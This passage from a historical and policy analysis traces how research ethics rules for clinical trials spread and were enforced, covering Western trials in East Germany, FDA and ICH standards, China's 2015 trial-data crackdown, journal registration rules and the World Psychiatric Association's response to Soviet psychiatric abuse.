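| Number | 220 trials with over 14,000 patients | Up to 900 studies, 321 of them well documented |
| Companies | 68 | 75, from 16 countries |
| Records | Health ministry and secret police files | State, secret police, hospital and company files; interviews |
| Consent | No information forms and no systematic record of consent | Anonymised lists of consent; no sign of systematic breaches of the rules of the time |

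### Did the patients know?

The two counts differ mainly because they cover different periods and types of study. Erices and colleagues included only the trials that the ministry had numbered consecutively from 1983. Hess's team counted from 1961 and also included animal experiments, tests of medical devices, follow-up studies and some trials that never finished. In their later study of the Stasi files, Erices and colleagues put the number of trials for the whole period from 1961 at 400 or more.

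The findings on consent also conflict less than they seem to, because Erices and colleagues searched government files, while at least some of the signed forms had stayed in the hospitals. Werner, König and colleagues found signed forms in a Leipzig hospital archive, in the records of two trials of Saizen, a growth hormone for children made by Serono (*Aspekty etyczne badań klinicznych zlecanych przez zachodnie firmy farmaceutyczne w NRD*, 2016). The parents of all 31 Leipzig girls in the second trial had consented in writing. The lack of forms in the ministry's files is therefore weak evidence that patients did not sign.

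A signature is also weak evidence that a patient understood. Serono supplied a four-page leaflet for parents, which the trial's East German director and the ministry's advisory office adapted into a much shorter version. Their version told parents that they could withdraw their child at any time, but it left out the children's insurance, the trial's international scale and the risk of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The parents gave the written consent that Serono required, but without information that the company had thought they should have.

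Hess's team could not establish what doctors usually told their patients. Charité calls its finding on consent incomplete because it rests on the lists and a few interviews. By contrast, the drug industry's association, vfa, stated in *Studien in der DDR mit vergleichbaren Standards wie im Westen durchgeführt* (2016) that patients had been informed and had agreed.

The project's own advisory board was more critical. Green members of parliament quoted its objections in questions to the German government, printed with the answers in the Bundestag's *Abschlussbericht zu DDR-Arzneimittelstudien im Auftrag westlicher pharmazeutischer Unternehmen* (2016). The board complained that the historians had seen only a small part of the companies' archives, after the companies had made a selection. It doubted that doctors and company staff would incriminate themselves in interviews, and said the patients'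 point of view was missing. The industry association, which paid a small part of the project's costs, says its members always opened their files when the historians asked.

The Green members also pointed to people with dementia who had agreed to take part, although they presumably could no longer consent. Hess's team treated these cases as individual lapses. Such cases would have been questionable in West Germany too, because its law had since 1978 generally required written consent from a person who could understand what the trial involved.

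Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Erices and colleagues looked for evidence that doctors had systematically informed their patients, while Hess's team looked for evidence that doctors had systematically broken the rules. Neither found any, which is what one would expect if nobody wrote down the conversations between doctors and patients. Hess's conclusion is still more useful for judging the worst accusations, because his team used more kinds of records, and neither team found that anyone had harmed patients deliberately or systematically.

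### What the secret police wanted

The Stasi watched the trials closely for spies and Western influence. It recruited an estimated 3 to 5% of doctors as informants, and successive heads of the drug advisory office worked for it. When its officers called a trial illegal, they meant that the doctors had not registered it centrally. According to Erices and colleagues, its files show little interest in whether patients had consented.

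The informants nevertheless passed on some of the sharpest criticism. One reported that companies wanted to run trials in East Germany that they could no longer run in developed capitalist countries because of ethical or scientific concerns. A Berlin professor told the Stasi that West German ethics committees were "practically preventing" trials that might endanger participants. If the informants were right, some of the trials were ethics dumping. Their reports may have been biased, since the Stasi expected the worst of Western companies, but Charité also found several cases in which companies used East Germany's shortage of medicines to run trials with designs that were no longer possible in the West.

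A trial of the heart drug ramipril shows how hard these cases are to judge. From 1987, the West German company Hoechst tested it against a placebo in 144 high-risk patients at twelve centres, all in East Germany. Fourteen patients died, most of them on ramipril, though the files contain no sign that the drug killed them. The placebo group received the usual treatment and was not denied an established one, because drugs of this type were only just coming into use. Hess's team found nothing in the company's archive to show that Hoechst had exploited the shortage, but the board had complained that the files were preselected, so this does not settle whether it did.

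The dictatorship did help the companies in other ways. Hospitals delivered results on time because the ministry overrode their separate interests, and there was no free press to report an accident. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals scope of Western drug testing in East Germany* (2016) quotes Hess saying the companies "benefited from totalitarianism". In his view, speed attracted them more than low fees did.

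### Why did East Germany follow Helsinki?

East Germany did not belong to the World Medical Association and had not formally committed to its Declaration of Helsinki, yet it appears not to have violated the Declaration. Jonathan Moreno and the historian Ulf Schmidt describe this as a puzzle in The Hastings Center's *Testing in the East*. Western companies had a good reason to follow the Declaration, since a sound trial protected their intellectual property, but they had the same reason elsewhere and often seem to have breached it there. Scholars can say little about the general pattern because they have hardly studied medical ethics under dictatorships, apart from the Nazi experiments and the political abuse of Soviet psychiatry.

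Part of the answer may be that East Germany complied with the Declaration less than it seems. A leaflet that conceals a risk is hard to reconcile with the Declaration, even if the parents sign. The standards of the time were also loose. For a trial of the abortion pill mifepristone, the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted spoken consent where that was the local custom.

East Germany passed a drug law in 1964 and added detailed rules for testing drugs on people in 1976. Doctors had to explain a trial's purpose and methods and obtain consent. The companies did not introduce the principle of consent, because it was in East German law well before the state began to sell trials in earnest. The country could also keep up with the Declaration of Helsinki without joining the World Medical Association, because the text was published. Werner and colleagues find that governments, including East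 Germany's, amended their drug laws as the Declaration changed.

East Germany did not always follow its own rules, as the first WHO trial of mifepristone showed. In late 1985 the WHO told the investigator in Greifswald to get approval from the local ethics committee and the drug authorities, and in mid-1986 it had to remind him. A working group on ethics at the health ministry looked at the trial, but the expert committee that was supposed to examine it never received the papers. Officials hid this from the WHO and ordered a review after the trial had started. They followed the procedure for the second trial.

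Hess's team found signs that hospitals followed the rule on consent only when the Western company insisted on it, as Serono did. Serono had reason to insist, because the first Saizen trial pooled results from several countries, and 52 of the 304 children it analysed were East German. A badly run centre in Leipzig could have damaged the whole study. The ministry wanted repeat business and could make its hospitals deliver what a contract required. Companies may have lacked such a partner in the countries where they broke the rules, but this is hard to check because Moreno and Schmidt do not name those countries.

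Surveillance is a poor explanation, since the Stasi cared so little about consent. The doctors' own standards may have mattered more. The director in Leipzig handwrote consent forms for twelve patients and had their parents sign them before the contract for the second Saizen trial existed. But he had already run one trial for Serono and knew what the company would ask for.

Werner and colleagues conclude that work for Western clients helped make written consent standard in East Germany. That is plausible, but all three teams studied trials for Western clients. To measure the clients' influence, historians would have to compare these trials with tests of East German drugs in the same hospitals.

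## How did market access, research money and training carry the rules?

Foreign companies and hospitals adopted many rules of research ethics to meet the conditions for selling drugs in the United States or receiving American research grants. Such conditional access has three parts: something outsiders want, a rule they must follow to get it, and a check on whether they followed it. In the East German drug trials, the government wanted Western currency and the protocols set the rules, but hospitals apparently followed the rule on consent only when the company insisted.

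Attaching rules to market access or research money can fail if outsiders find the same reward elsewhere, the rule leaves out something important, or nobody checks compliance. American funders also paid for training in research ethics. There is no penalty for ignoring this training, so its effect depends on people wanting to use what they have learned.

### How a foreign trial reaches the American market

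Suppose a company tested an asthma drug in Polish hospitals in the 1990s and later hoped to sell it in the United States. Before a US trial, the company would have had to file an investigational new drug application (IND), which gives the FDA 30 days to review the plan for safety. A trial held entirely abroad does not need an IND, so the company could have finished the Polish trial before the FDA knew about it.

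The FDA could still refuse to count the results of a foreign trial. According to UNC Bioethics, in 1975 the FDA made the Declaration of Helsinki a condition of entry to the "lucrative American market". The trial had to follow either the Declaration or the law of the host country, whichever protected participants better. According to the FDA's *Acceptance of Foreign Clinical Studies* (2001), the agency first wrote the 1964 text into its regulations, then replaced it with the 1975 version in 1981 and the 1989 version in 1991. The 1964 text did not mention ethics committees, so the Declaration's requirement of committee review became part of the FDA's condition only in 1981.

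Since October 2008, the FDA has required foreign trials submitted without an IND to follow GCP, under a rule it explains in *Human Subject Protection* (2008). The company must name the ethics committee that approved the trial and summarise the committee's decision. It must also describe how doctors obtained consent, what participants received for taking part, how it monitored the trial and how it trained the investigators. The FDA must be able to verify the data at the hospital. If a trial does not meet these requirements, the FDA will not accept it as evidence that the drug works, but will still check the data for signs of danger.

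This is a heavy penalty for a company that has spent years on a drug, but it comes too late for the patients. *The Globalization of Clinical Trials* (2001), a report by the US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, points out that patients have already taken the risk by the time the FDA can object.

The 2008 rule probably changed little in the hospitals. The FDA estimated that companies submitted about 575 such trials a year and that the extra paperwork would take up to 32 hours per trial at roughly $30 an hour, or less than $1,000 per trial. All seven companies the FDA interviewed said they already followed GCP. The sample is small and the companies had an obvious reason to say so, but their answer is plausible because a company that wants to sell a drug in several countries has to satisfy several regulators with the same trial.

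### Why the FDA dropped the Declaration

The FDA's main complaint was that it did not control the text of the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association can revise the Declaration at any time, and when it did so in October 2000, the FDA had to explain that its own regulations still referred to the 1989 version. The FDA also wanted more detail on monitoring and record-keeping than a short statement of principles could give.

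It also disagreed with the new version. Paragraph 29 said that researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one and use a placebo where no proven treatment existed. Paragraph 30 said that once a study ended, every participant should have access to the best treatment it had identified.

*Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* recounts how the quarrel over placebos had intensified in the 1990s because of trials of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. Doctors already knew that a long course of AZT worked, but most poor countries could not afford it. Researchers tested a shorter, cheaper course in those countries against a placebo. Critics objected that some babies in the placebo groups would catch an infection that doctors knew how to prevent. Defenders replied that the mothers would have received no AZT outside the trial,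 and that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing.

Regulators also have a statistical reason to want placebos. Suppose a trial gives a new depression drug to 100 patients and an established drug to another 100, and 50 in each group improve. The drugs may work equally well, or neither may have done much in this trial because 48 patients in each group would have improved on a placebo. Researchers can't tell which without a placebo group. This problem is worst for illnesses that often improve without treatment. It is a good argument for placebos when delaying treatment does little harm, but a much weaker one when patients may die.

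The FDA instead argued from American law, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The agency thought paragraph 29 would impose a different standard. It considered access to treatment after a trial a matter of health policy outside its responsibility.

In *U.S. Exceptionalism Comes to Research Ethics* (2005), Peter Lurie, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, and the Brazilian infectious disease specialist Dirceu Greco accused the FDA of escaping the Declaration of Helsinki after failing to change it. They said the FDA had already pushed through a "clarification" that allowed placebos in studies of minor conditions, but could not reverse the provision on treatment after trials. They noted that the GCP guideline did not cover conflicts of interest, publishing results or treatment after a trial, and asked why the FDA did not require both documents.

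The FDA answered that other American rules covered investigators' financial interests and, in some cases, the publication of results. It had no such answer on treatment after the trial, so the critics were right that the change removed something. But they were asking a lot of a regulator, because few governments would let a private association amend their drug law. The European Union's clinical trials directive also mentioned the Declaration, but its articles did not make it binding.

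Other countries do not seem to have followed the American example and dropped the Declaration, although some critics predicted they would. In a later survey, *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, 30 of the 32 regulators that replied called the Declaration relevant to their work, though this does not show that they enforce any of it.

### Who wrote good clinical practice?

ICH began in 1990 with the drug regulators and drug industry associations of the United States, the European Union and Japan. They completed their GCP guideline in 1996. According to *Clinical Research in Resource-Limited Settings*, the project grew out of differences between national standards, which had obliged the FDA to reject some foreign trial data. A rejection could force a company to repeat a trial on new patients, so a common standard saved money and spared people unnecessary experiments.

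Countries outside the three regions had no vote on the guideline, but many wanted the trials. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted the foreign investigators who worked under INDs. Between 1991–1993 and 1997–1999, their number rose from 0 to 170 in Russia, from 4 to 190 in Poland and from 6 to 271 in Argentina. Companies told the office that they could recruit patients faster in these countries and hoped to sell drugs there later. They also credited new international agreements that made it easier for the FDA to accept foreign data.

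Wanting the contract was therefore enough reason for a Moscow hospital to adopt GCP, whether or not its staff admired American ethics or trusted the American government. Governments had a similar reason to write the standard into law, and some countries used the guideline as a model for their laws on trials. Conditional access worked in Russia, a former enemy, within a decade of the Cold War's end, though only after communism had collapsed.

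Lurie and Greco complained that consumers and developing countries had almost no say in the guideline, whereas 82 national medical associations backed the Declaration. The FDA replied that 27 countries took part in ICH and that anyone could comment on its drafts. But 25 of those countries were members of the European Union, and being able to comment on a draft did not give anyone a vote on it.

ICH adopted its latest revision of the guideline in January 2025. The revision encourages companies to focus their monitoring on what matters most for participants' safety and the reliability of the results, rather than checking every entry equally closely.

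### How thin were the checks?

FDA inspections did not keep pace with the trials. During the 1990s the number of foreign investigators in the FDA's database rose sixteenfold, from 271 to 4,458, while its inspections of foreign investigators only tripled, from 22 to 64 a year. The inspector general concluded in 2001 that the FDA could not assure the same protection abroad as at home.

Nine years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) examined the drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that the FDA had approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the applications with enough information, 80% contained foreign data. The office could not check another eight applications because the FDA could not find them.

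| Trials behind products approved in fiscal year 2008 | United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 67,169 | 232,532 |
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| Inspections of investigators | 102 | 45 |
| Share of sites inspected | 1.9% | 0.7% |

One Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants inflates the foreign total, but the imbalance in inspections remains without it. Inspectors visited sites in only 20 of the 72 countries. They visited none in Peru, which had 13,628 participants, more than all but three other countries. They also visited none in Denmark or Norway, so patients at uninspected sites were not necessarily in danger. But the FDA had to rely on others to check the sites it did not visit, and local regulators did not have to share their findings with it.

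Even a small chance of inspection may have some effect. If the FDA had chosen sites at random, a foreign doctor would have had a 0.7% chance of a visit, but a company with 100 foreign sites would have had about a 50% chance of at least one (1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.5). Inspectors actually preferred sites with many participants, so they were more likely to visit the sites that mattered most to a company's results. The condition therefore probably had more influence on companies than on individual doctors, and the companies had to supervise the doctors.

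For most trials, the FDA's reviewers relied mainly on the company's own statement that it had followed good clinical practice (GCP). When the FDA did inspect a trial, it focused on whether the data were accurate. Inspectors also looked at consent forms and the investigator's correspondence with the ethics committee, but did not inspect the committee itself. In 2000 the FDA made nearly 250 inspections of American committees and none of foreign ones, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

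Some of the obstacles to foreign inspections were mundane. Inspectors needed visas, and airfare alone could cost more than the $2,500 that the FDA budgeted for an inspection. Sometimes they also had to arrange visits through a foreign ministry or parliament, which gave the host plenty of warning. Occasionally a hospital reported just before a visit that documents were missing.

### China checks its own trials

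China issued its first GCP rules in 1998 and began accrediting trial hospitals in 2004, as *China's drug clinical trial institution record-keeping system* describes. Companies could apparently ignore much of this for years. China's regulator, then called the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), had not inspected trials on a large scale before 2015, according to Chen, Chen and Chen (2021) in a study of drug trial costs at Chinese hospitals.

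On 22 July 2015 the CFDA ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending applications, mostly for generic drugs, to check their own trial data. A company that found problems could withdraw its application. If it did not withdraw and inspectors then found false data, the CFDA would refuse all of the company's applications for three years. A hospital that had taken part in fraud would lose its accreditation.

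The penalty gave companies a reason to withdraw doubtful applications. Suppose a company had ten applications of equal value, one of them with doubtful data. Withdrawing that one would leave it with nine, while keeping it would put all ten at risk, if a three-year exclusion is treated as a total loss. The company would therefore do better to withdraw if it thought the chance of being caught was above 10%. That chance was high, because the CFDA intended to inspect the trials behind every application before approving it.

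At first, most companies stood by their data. The *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) from CFDI, the regulator's inspection centre, states that companies had withdrawn 317 applications, or 20%, by 28 August. In November the CFDA published its inspection criteria and refused the first 11 drugs. Between 26 November and 20 January it announced the withdrawal of another 805 applications. The timing suggests that companies responded less to the request to check their data than to the evidence that inspectors would come.

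By January 2016 companies had withdrawn, or the CFDA had rejected, 1,184 applications. That was 73% of the total, or 81% excluding the 165 drugs exempt from trials, according to GaBI Online's *China's CFDA rejects more than 80% of drug applications* (2016). Some newspapers concluded that 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent. The CFDA disputed this, as Fierce Pharma's *CFDA disputes claim that 80% of Chinese trials faked data* reports. The objection was reasonable, since a company might withdraw because it had lost records, or because it did not know what its contractors had done and did not want to risk an inspection.

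The inspections still turned up a great deal of fraud. By the end of June 2016, inspectors had examined 68 drugs and the CFDA had refused 30, almost all after bioequivalence trials, which test whether a copy of a drug acts in the body like the original. In one case, researchers had substituted the copy for the original, so they compared the copy with itself and found a match. In another, a hospital employee had signed temperature records from the months before they were hired. One laboratory had finished its analysis in July 2010 on a machine whose factory certificate was dated March 2011. In some larger trials, researchers had filled in the patients' diaries themselves.

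These are mainly offences against accurate data, but they also wrong the participants, who took a drug or gave blood for results that somebody then invented. An inspector who compares timestamps can easily miss that a patient did not understand the consent form. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China*, a review of later studies, still found problems with informed consent, records and adherence to protocols.

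Companies started spending more on their trials. Chen and colleagues compared contracts at three hospitals and found that the average cost of a Chinese lung cancer trial, evidently per patient, rose from about 26,300 yuan in 2013–2015 to 48,900 yuan in 2016–2018. Most of the increase paid for coordinators, who handle paperwork for doctors and whom Chinese companies had hardly used before. Chen and colleagues think the coordinators improved quality but warn that some now assess patients' treatment, which is the doctor's job.

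### China joins the rule-makers

In June 2017, less than two years after the order, the CFDA joined ICH as its eighth regulatory member and promised to apply ICH standards step by step. GaBI Online's *China adopts ICH guidelines and collaborates with UK* reported that the agency planned to adopt five ICH guidelines from February 2018. In June 2018 the ICH assembly elected it to the management committee (ICH, 2018). China was therefore a member when ICH revised the GCP guideline in 2025, and no longer only a recipient of the rules.

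China's motives for joining the ICH seem to have been largely commercial. FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* reports that the CFDA wanted foreign drugs to reach Chinese patients faster and Chinese industry to become more competitive. *CFDA officially accepted as member of int'l standards organization* (2017), from the state television service CGTN, mentions the hope of selling Chinese medicines abroad. Slides from a workshop on generic drugs, published by the FDA (2017), use the phrase "Survival of the fittest" to sum up what membership would mean for domestic companies.

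Foreign markets gave China a reason to adopt the international standard, but the pressure that exposed the bad data came from its own government. The CFDA controlled access to the Chinese market and could send inspectors to any hospital without needing visas. An outside regulator has none of these advantages. If the Chinese government had not wanted better trials for its own reasons, the FDA's occasional visits could hardly have exposed fraud on this scale.

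Following the common standard did not guarantee Chinese companies entry to the American market. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, after its advisers voted 14 to 1 for another trial. The only large trial took place entirely in China and compared the drug with chemotherapy alone, which was no longer the usual treatment in the United States. The objections were scientifically reasonable, but a Chinese company might well conclude that good records were not enough to win approval.

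Political distrust has since become more explicit. In June 2025 the FDA halted new trials that would send Americans' cells to laboratories in China and other "hostile countries" for genetic engineering. It said participants in some trials had not been told about the transfer. The complaint is about informed consent, a principle that the United States and China both accept, but the FDA applied the halt only to countries that Washington considers hostile. If companies expect to be excluded whatever they do, they lose a reason to follow the rules.

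### Research money

*Research Ethics Committees (RECS)/Institutional Review Boards (IRBS) and the Globalization of Clinical Research* (Nichols, 2016) reviews the American requirement that an ethics committee approve federally funded studies on people. This requirement extends to foreign partners through a document called an assurance. Before a hospital in Uganda can run a study with money from the US health department, it must promise in writing to follow the American regulations on research with people and use a committee registered with the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP).

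A funder is in a stronger position than a drug regulator because it can require an ethics committee before the first patient enrols and stop paying if something goes wrong. It can also set rules for research that no company wants to turn into a product, such as a study of how malaria spreads. However, a hospital's assurance is only a promise, and although it proves that the hospital has a committee, that committee may approve whatever the director sends it.

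The funder's influence also lasts only as long as its funding. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped issuing grants that let American universities pass part of the money to foreign partners. It said it first needed a better way to track these payments and planned to fund foreign partners separately. A month earlier, it had barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its restricted-access research databases for security reasons. A hospital that can no longer get American money or data has no need to file an assurance with the American government.

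### Training people to run committees

A rule requiring an ethics committee is of little use where nobody knows how to run one. In 2000 the Fogarty International Center, the part of the NIH that handles international research, began paying for people from poorer countries to study research ethics. By 2012 it had spent over $40 million, nearly half of it on grants that supported training in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The features and qualities of online training modules in research ethics*.

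The Fogarty Center paid for a University of Maryland programme that trained researchers and committee members in Egypt, along with others from the Arab world. UNESCO and the WHO's regional office in Cairo also supported courses. *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*, a survey of those committees, still found a need for training.

Students in the Johns Hopkins programme for Africa spent about six months in the United States, where they took courses and watched American ethics committees at work, and then went home to carry out a project of their own. The programme trained 30 people from 14 countries, according to *Evaluating institutional capacity for research ethics in Africa*. In 2010 it began working with one African institution at a time instead, training several of its staff and holding workshops on site. Universities in Botswana, Uganda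 and Zambia later formed a consortium with Johns Hopkins, according to *Health Research Ethics in Southern Africa*.

The change makes sense because one trained person in a hospital can explain what a committee should ask but cannot do its work alone, and may soon leave for a better job. In *Research Ethics Committees in Africa*, Kass, Hyder and colleagues (2007) write that even a few trained people changed policy and practice at several institutions, but that more teaching and more committees cannot guarantee ethical research. Some of these researchers ran the training, so their report of its benefits deserves more caution than their warning about its limits.

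Training has an advantage over conditional access because people keep what they have learned when the money stops. It also teaches the reasons for a rule, so committee members can apply them to cases the forms don't cover. But the US government paid for these courses in countries that were mostly poor and friendly to the United States. A rival government would have more reason to suspect a foreign programme that selects its young officials and teaches them ethics.

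### Whose ethics?

Conditions of this kind let a rich country decide how researchers in a poorer one treat their patients, which critics call ethical imperialism. The poorer country has no vote on the rule, and its hospitals may not be able to afford to refuse the contract.

The FDA answers that its rule leaves local law in force and lets each country decide much of the detail, including who sits on an ethics committee. Some flexibility was unavoidable, because even within the European Union no two of the 15 member states had the same system of review, as *Ethical Review and the Globalization of Clinical Trials* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2002) observed.

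The FDA has to decide somehow which data to accept. If it accepted any accurate result without asking how researchers had obtained it, companies would have a reason to run trials wherever patients had the least protection. Consent and committee review are not uniquely American. Germany and Soviet Russia required consent before the United States did, and the Declaration of Helsinki recommended committees to doctors everywhere.

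This reply works for the rules that nearly everyone shares, but not for placebos or treatment after a trial, where countries disagreed. On those questions, Lurie and Greco accused Washington of relaxing a standard that poor countries valued, not of imposing one that was too strict. They said it could do so because it controlled the market. China could respond to that kind of power by joining ICH and winning a seat on its management committee. A small country whose hospitals depend on foreign trials has much less chance of doing the same.

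## What could journals and professional societies enforce?

Medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials, which got researchers in many countries, including China, to register theirs. Journals and professional societies achieved much less when a state was responsible for the abuse. They could reject a paper or threaten to expel a member, but they could not inspect a locked ward or trace a transplanted liver to its donor.

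Journal editors and professional societies control only publication and membership, which matter to doctors who want a reputation abroad. Editors and societies can withhold these without any government's permission, but they cannot keep a product off the market as a drug regulator can.

### The registration rule

In the early 2000s, doctors and patients learned of undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller rofecoxib. In September 2004 the 11 member journals of the ICMJE, among them *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published a joint editorial against hiding trials with unwelcome results, *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen et al., 2004). The journals said they would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule covered trials that began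 enrolling after 1 July 2005. Researchers with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

The editors accepted any register that was free to read, open to everyone, searchable, and run by a non-profit organisation that checked that entries were valid. They knew of only one that qualified, the US National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov.

The September deadline quickly increased registration. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 entries on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, a 73% increase in under five months. New entries peaked in the weeks around the deadline.

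American law can't explain this jump. It already required companies to register trials, but only those testing drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions under an IND, the application a company files before an American trial. In May, 4% of the companies' registered trials fell outside the IND system, compared with 45% of those they added by October. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October, and about half of the new ones took place outside the United States. The editors' rule thus reached many researchers not covered by the law.

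Some companies registered their trials but revealed little about them. In May 2005, Merck's entries for 120 of its 132 drug trials gave no specific name or serial number for the drug. In *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005), published that month, the editors complained that some companies were entering phrases such as "investigational drug" and warned that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. The editors also adopted a list of 20 required items drawn up by the WHO's advisers. By October, only one of Merck's 184 entries was still vague.

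The companies disclosed less about what they planned to measure. They left the main outcome blank in 24% of the trials they added that summer, and Novartis filled it in for only 8 of 239. Without a stated main outcome, readers can't detect selective reporting.

### China sets up its own register

West China Hospital in Chengdu founded the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry after the editors' announcement, according to *Re-analysis of the current status of clinical trial registration in China* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The registry opened in 2005. In 2007 the health ministry made it the country's official register, and that July it joined the WHO's international platform, which lets readers search many national registers at once. WHO (2007) said that the journals' rule gave companies and research institutions a strong incentive to register trials.

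The editors had meanwhile made it easier for other countries to comply. Researchers and government agencies had asked them to recognise local registers, and in June 2007 they agreed to accept any primary register in the WHO's network (Laine, Horton and colleagues, *Clinical trial registration*). A Chinese team could now satisfy an American or British journal without sending its plans to an American government agency. The journals still set the condition, but a Chinese hospital ran the register, which probably made the rule easier for Beijing to support.

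Counting registered trials is easier than judging the entries. Li and colleagues reviewed 94 articles analysing the Chinese register. Of these, 89 reported how many trials it contained, but only five examined whether entries were complete and four assessed the quality of their content. Li and colleagues conclude that problems with quality remain.

### Late entries and missing results

Laine and colleagues wrote in 2007 that trial registration had been the exception three years earlier and was now the rule. By then ClinicalTrials.gov held over 40,000 trials. But many researchers registered only after their trial had begun, which defeats much of the purpose. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, cite a review that put the rate of registration before enrolment at 3% in 2009 and 21% in 2013. More recent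 studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology trials and 69% in Swiss trials. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but in each of them at least 31% of trials broke the requirement to register before enrolment.

Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without registering them properly. The researchers had registered most of them late, typically by about six months, and had not registered 23 at all. Other journals, and in one case *The BMJ* itself, eventually published 155 of the trials. Although editors had noticed the breaches, 96 of the 176 trials (55%) appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations and so supposedly enforced the registration rule. Only 24 of the published articles disclosed the problem.

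The study began with trials that editors had already flagged as suspicious, so it is little help in estimating how common late registration is. It is better evidence about the penalty, which for most teams seems to have been a delay and publication in a less prestigious journal.

Some of the breaches were probably honest mistakes. American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, and some researchers think that an ethics committee's approval counts as registration. But only about one in ten late registrations was less than 20 days late. *The BMJ* later asked researchers whose trials had been registered late whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who replied, 60 incorrectly said yes.

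Editors have a weak incentive to be strict. An editor who rejects an interesting trial loses it to a competitor, and the public gains little if the competitor publishes it without comment. The ICMJE cannot check whether journals follow its recommendations. In April 2025, the ICMJE stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to follow them because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that anyone reports the results. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the studies that American law very probably requires to report results have posted none on ClinicalTrials.gov. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It has also sent formal notices of noncompliance, most recently in October to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

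The European figures are harder to interpret. The campaign group TranspariMED, for which Bruckner wrote *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026), publicised a study in May 2026 that found half of European drug trials broke a new transparency law. By November, the European regulator's figures showed results missing for less than 10% of the trials due to report. The gap may be partly due to differences in what each side counts, because regulators do not appear to check whether an uploaded document contains everything the law requires. An independent Polish dashboard gives a third rate.

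These disputes are possible only because the trials are registered. Before 2005, a company could abandon a disappointing trial, and outsiders often would not have known it existed.

### Soviet psychiatry

Registering a trial is easy, and few governments had a reason to prevent it. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies, faced a much harder problem in the 1970s, when Soviet psychiatrists were confining political dissidents in mental hospitals. The case tested what a medical society could do about doctors in a rival state, although it involved the abuse of treatment rather than research.

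The abuse relied on a broad definition of schizophrenia. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the leading Soviet psychiatrist, included a "sluggish" form that often showed no signs beyond minor changes in personality. Psychiatrists could then declare a critic of the government legally incompetent. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled about 150 pages of psychiatric reports on prominent dissidents to the West and asked psychiatrists to discuss them at their next world congress, in Mexico City. The Soviet authorities jailed Bukovsky, and the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) took no action. Its general secretary, Denis Leigh, said that the WPA had no obligation to accept one member society's complaint against another, according to Shyrokova's *Debates within the Western Scientific Community on Repressive Psychiatric Practices* (2014).

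### Why Western psychiatrists hesitated

Many Western psychiatrists did not want a confrontation, and some of their reasons were respectable. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, by Kosenko and Steger, uses West German archives to identify these reasons. Relations between the blocs were improving, and expelling the Soviet society from the WPA would have ended joint research. Psychiatrists assumed that every country had some cases of abuse and at first thought the Soviet ones were isolated. They could not examine the patients, and the WPA's leaders thought it unfair to condemn a member before hearing its side. Several West Germans felt that, after the Nazi crimes, their country had no right to be the first accuser.

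Some also worried that if the Soviet society left, the WPA would lose standing as a world body and Soviet psychiatrists who had harmed nobody would lose their foreign contacts.

A visit in October 1973 showed how hard it was to establish the facts when the accused were the hosts. After a conference in Soviet Armenia and Georgia, 13 Western participants went to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, which examined dissidents for the authorities. They evaluated six patients' records and helped examine one man, whom their hosts presented as a typical case. The visitors drew no firm conclusion, but Soviet propaganda spread the rumour that they had confirmed the diagnoses. At about the same time, the Soviet state was punishing the psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman, who had written an independent assessment of a dissident general that contradicted the official one. Soviet doctors were best placed to check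 a diagnosis, but they risked prison for doing so.

### From the Declaration of Hawaii to the Soviet exit

The WPA found it easier to write general rules. It asked three Scandinavians, whom both blocs could accept as neutral, to study the ethics of psychiatry. One of them, Clarence Blomquist, drafted a code that required informed consent, confidentiality and an independent check on compulsory treatment, and banned the abuse of psychiatry. Delegates adopted it at the Honolulu congress in 1977 as the Declaration of Hawaii.

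The declaration did not mention the Soviet Union, but a British resolution condemning Soviet abuses passed by 90 votes to 88, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat*. The Polish and Romanian delegates stayed away, and the resolution might have failed if they had come and voted with the Soviets. An American proposal for a committee to review complaints from any country passed by 121 to 66.

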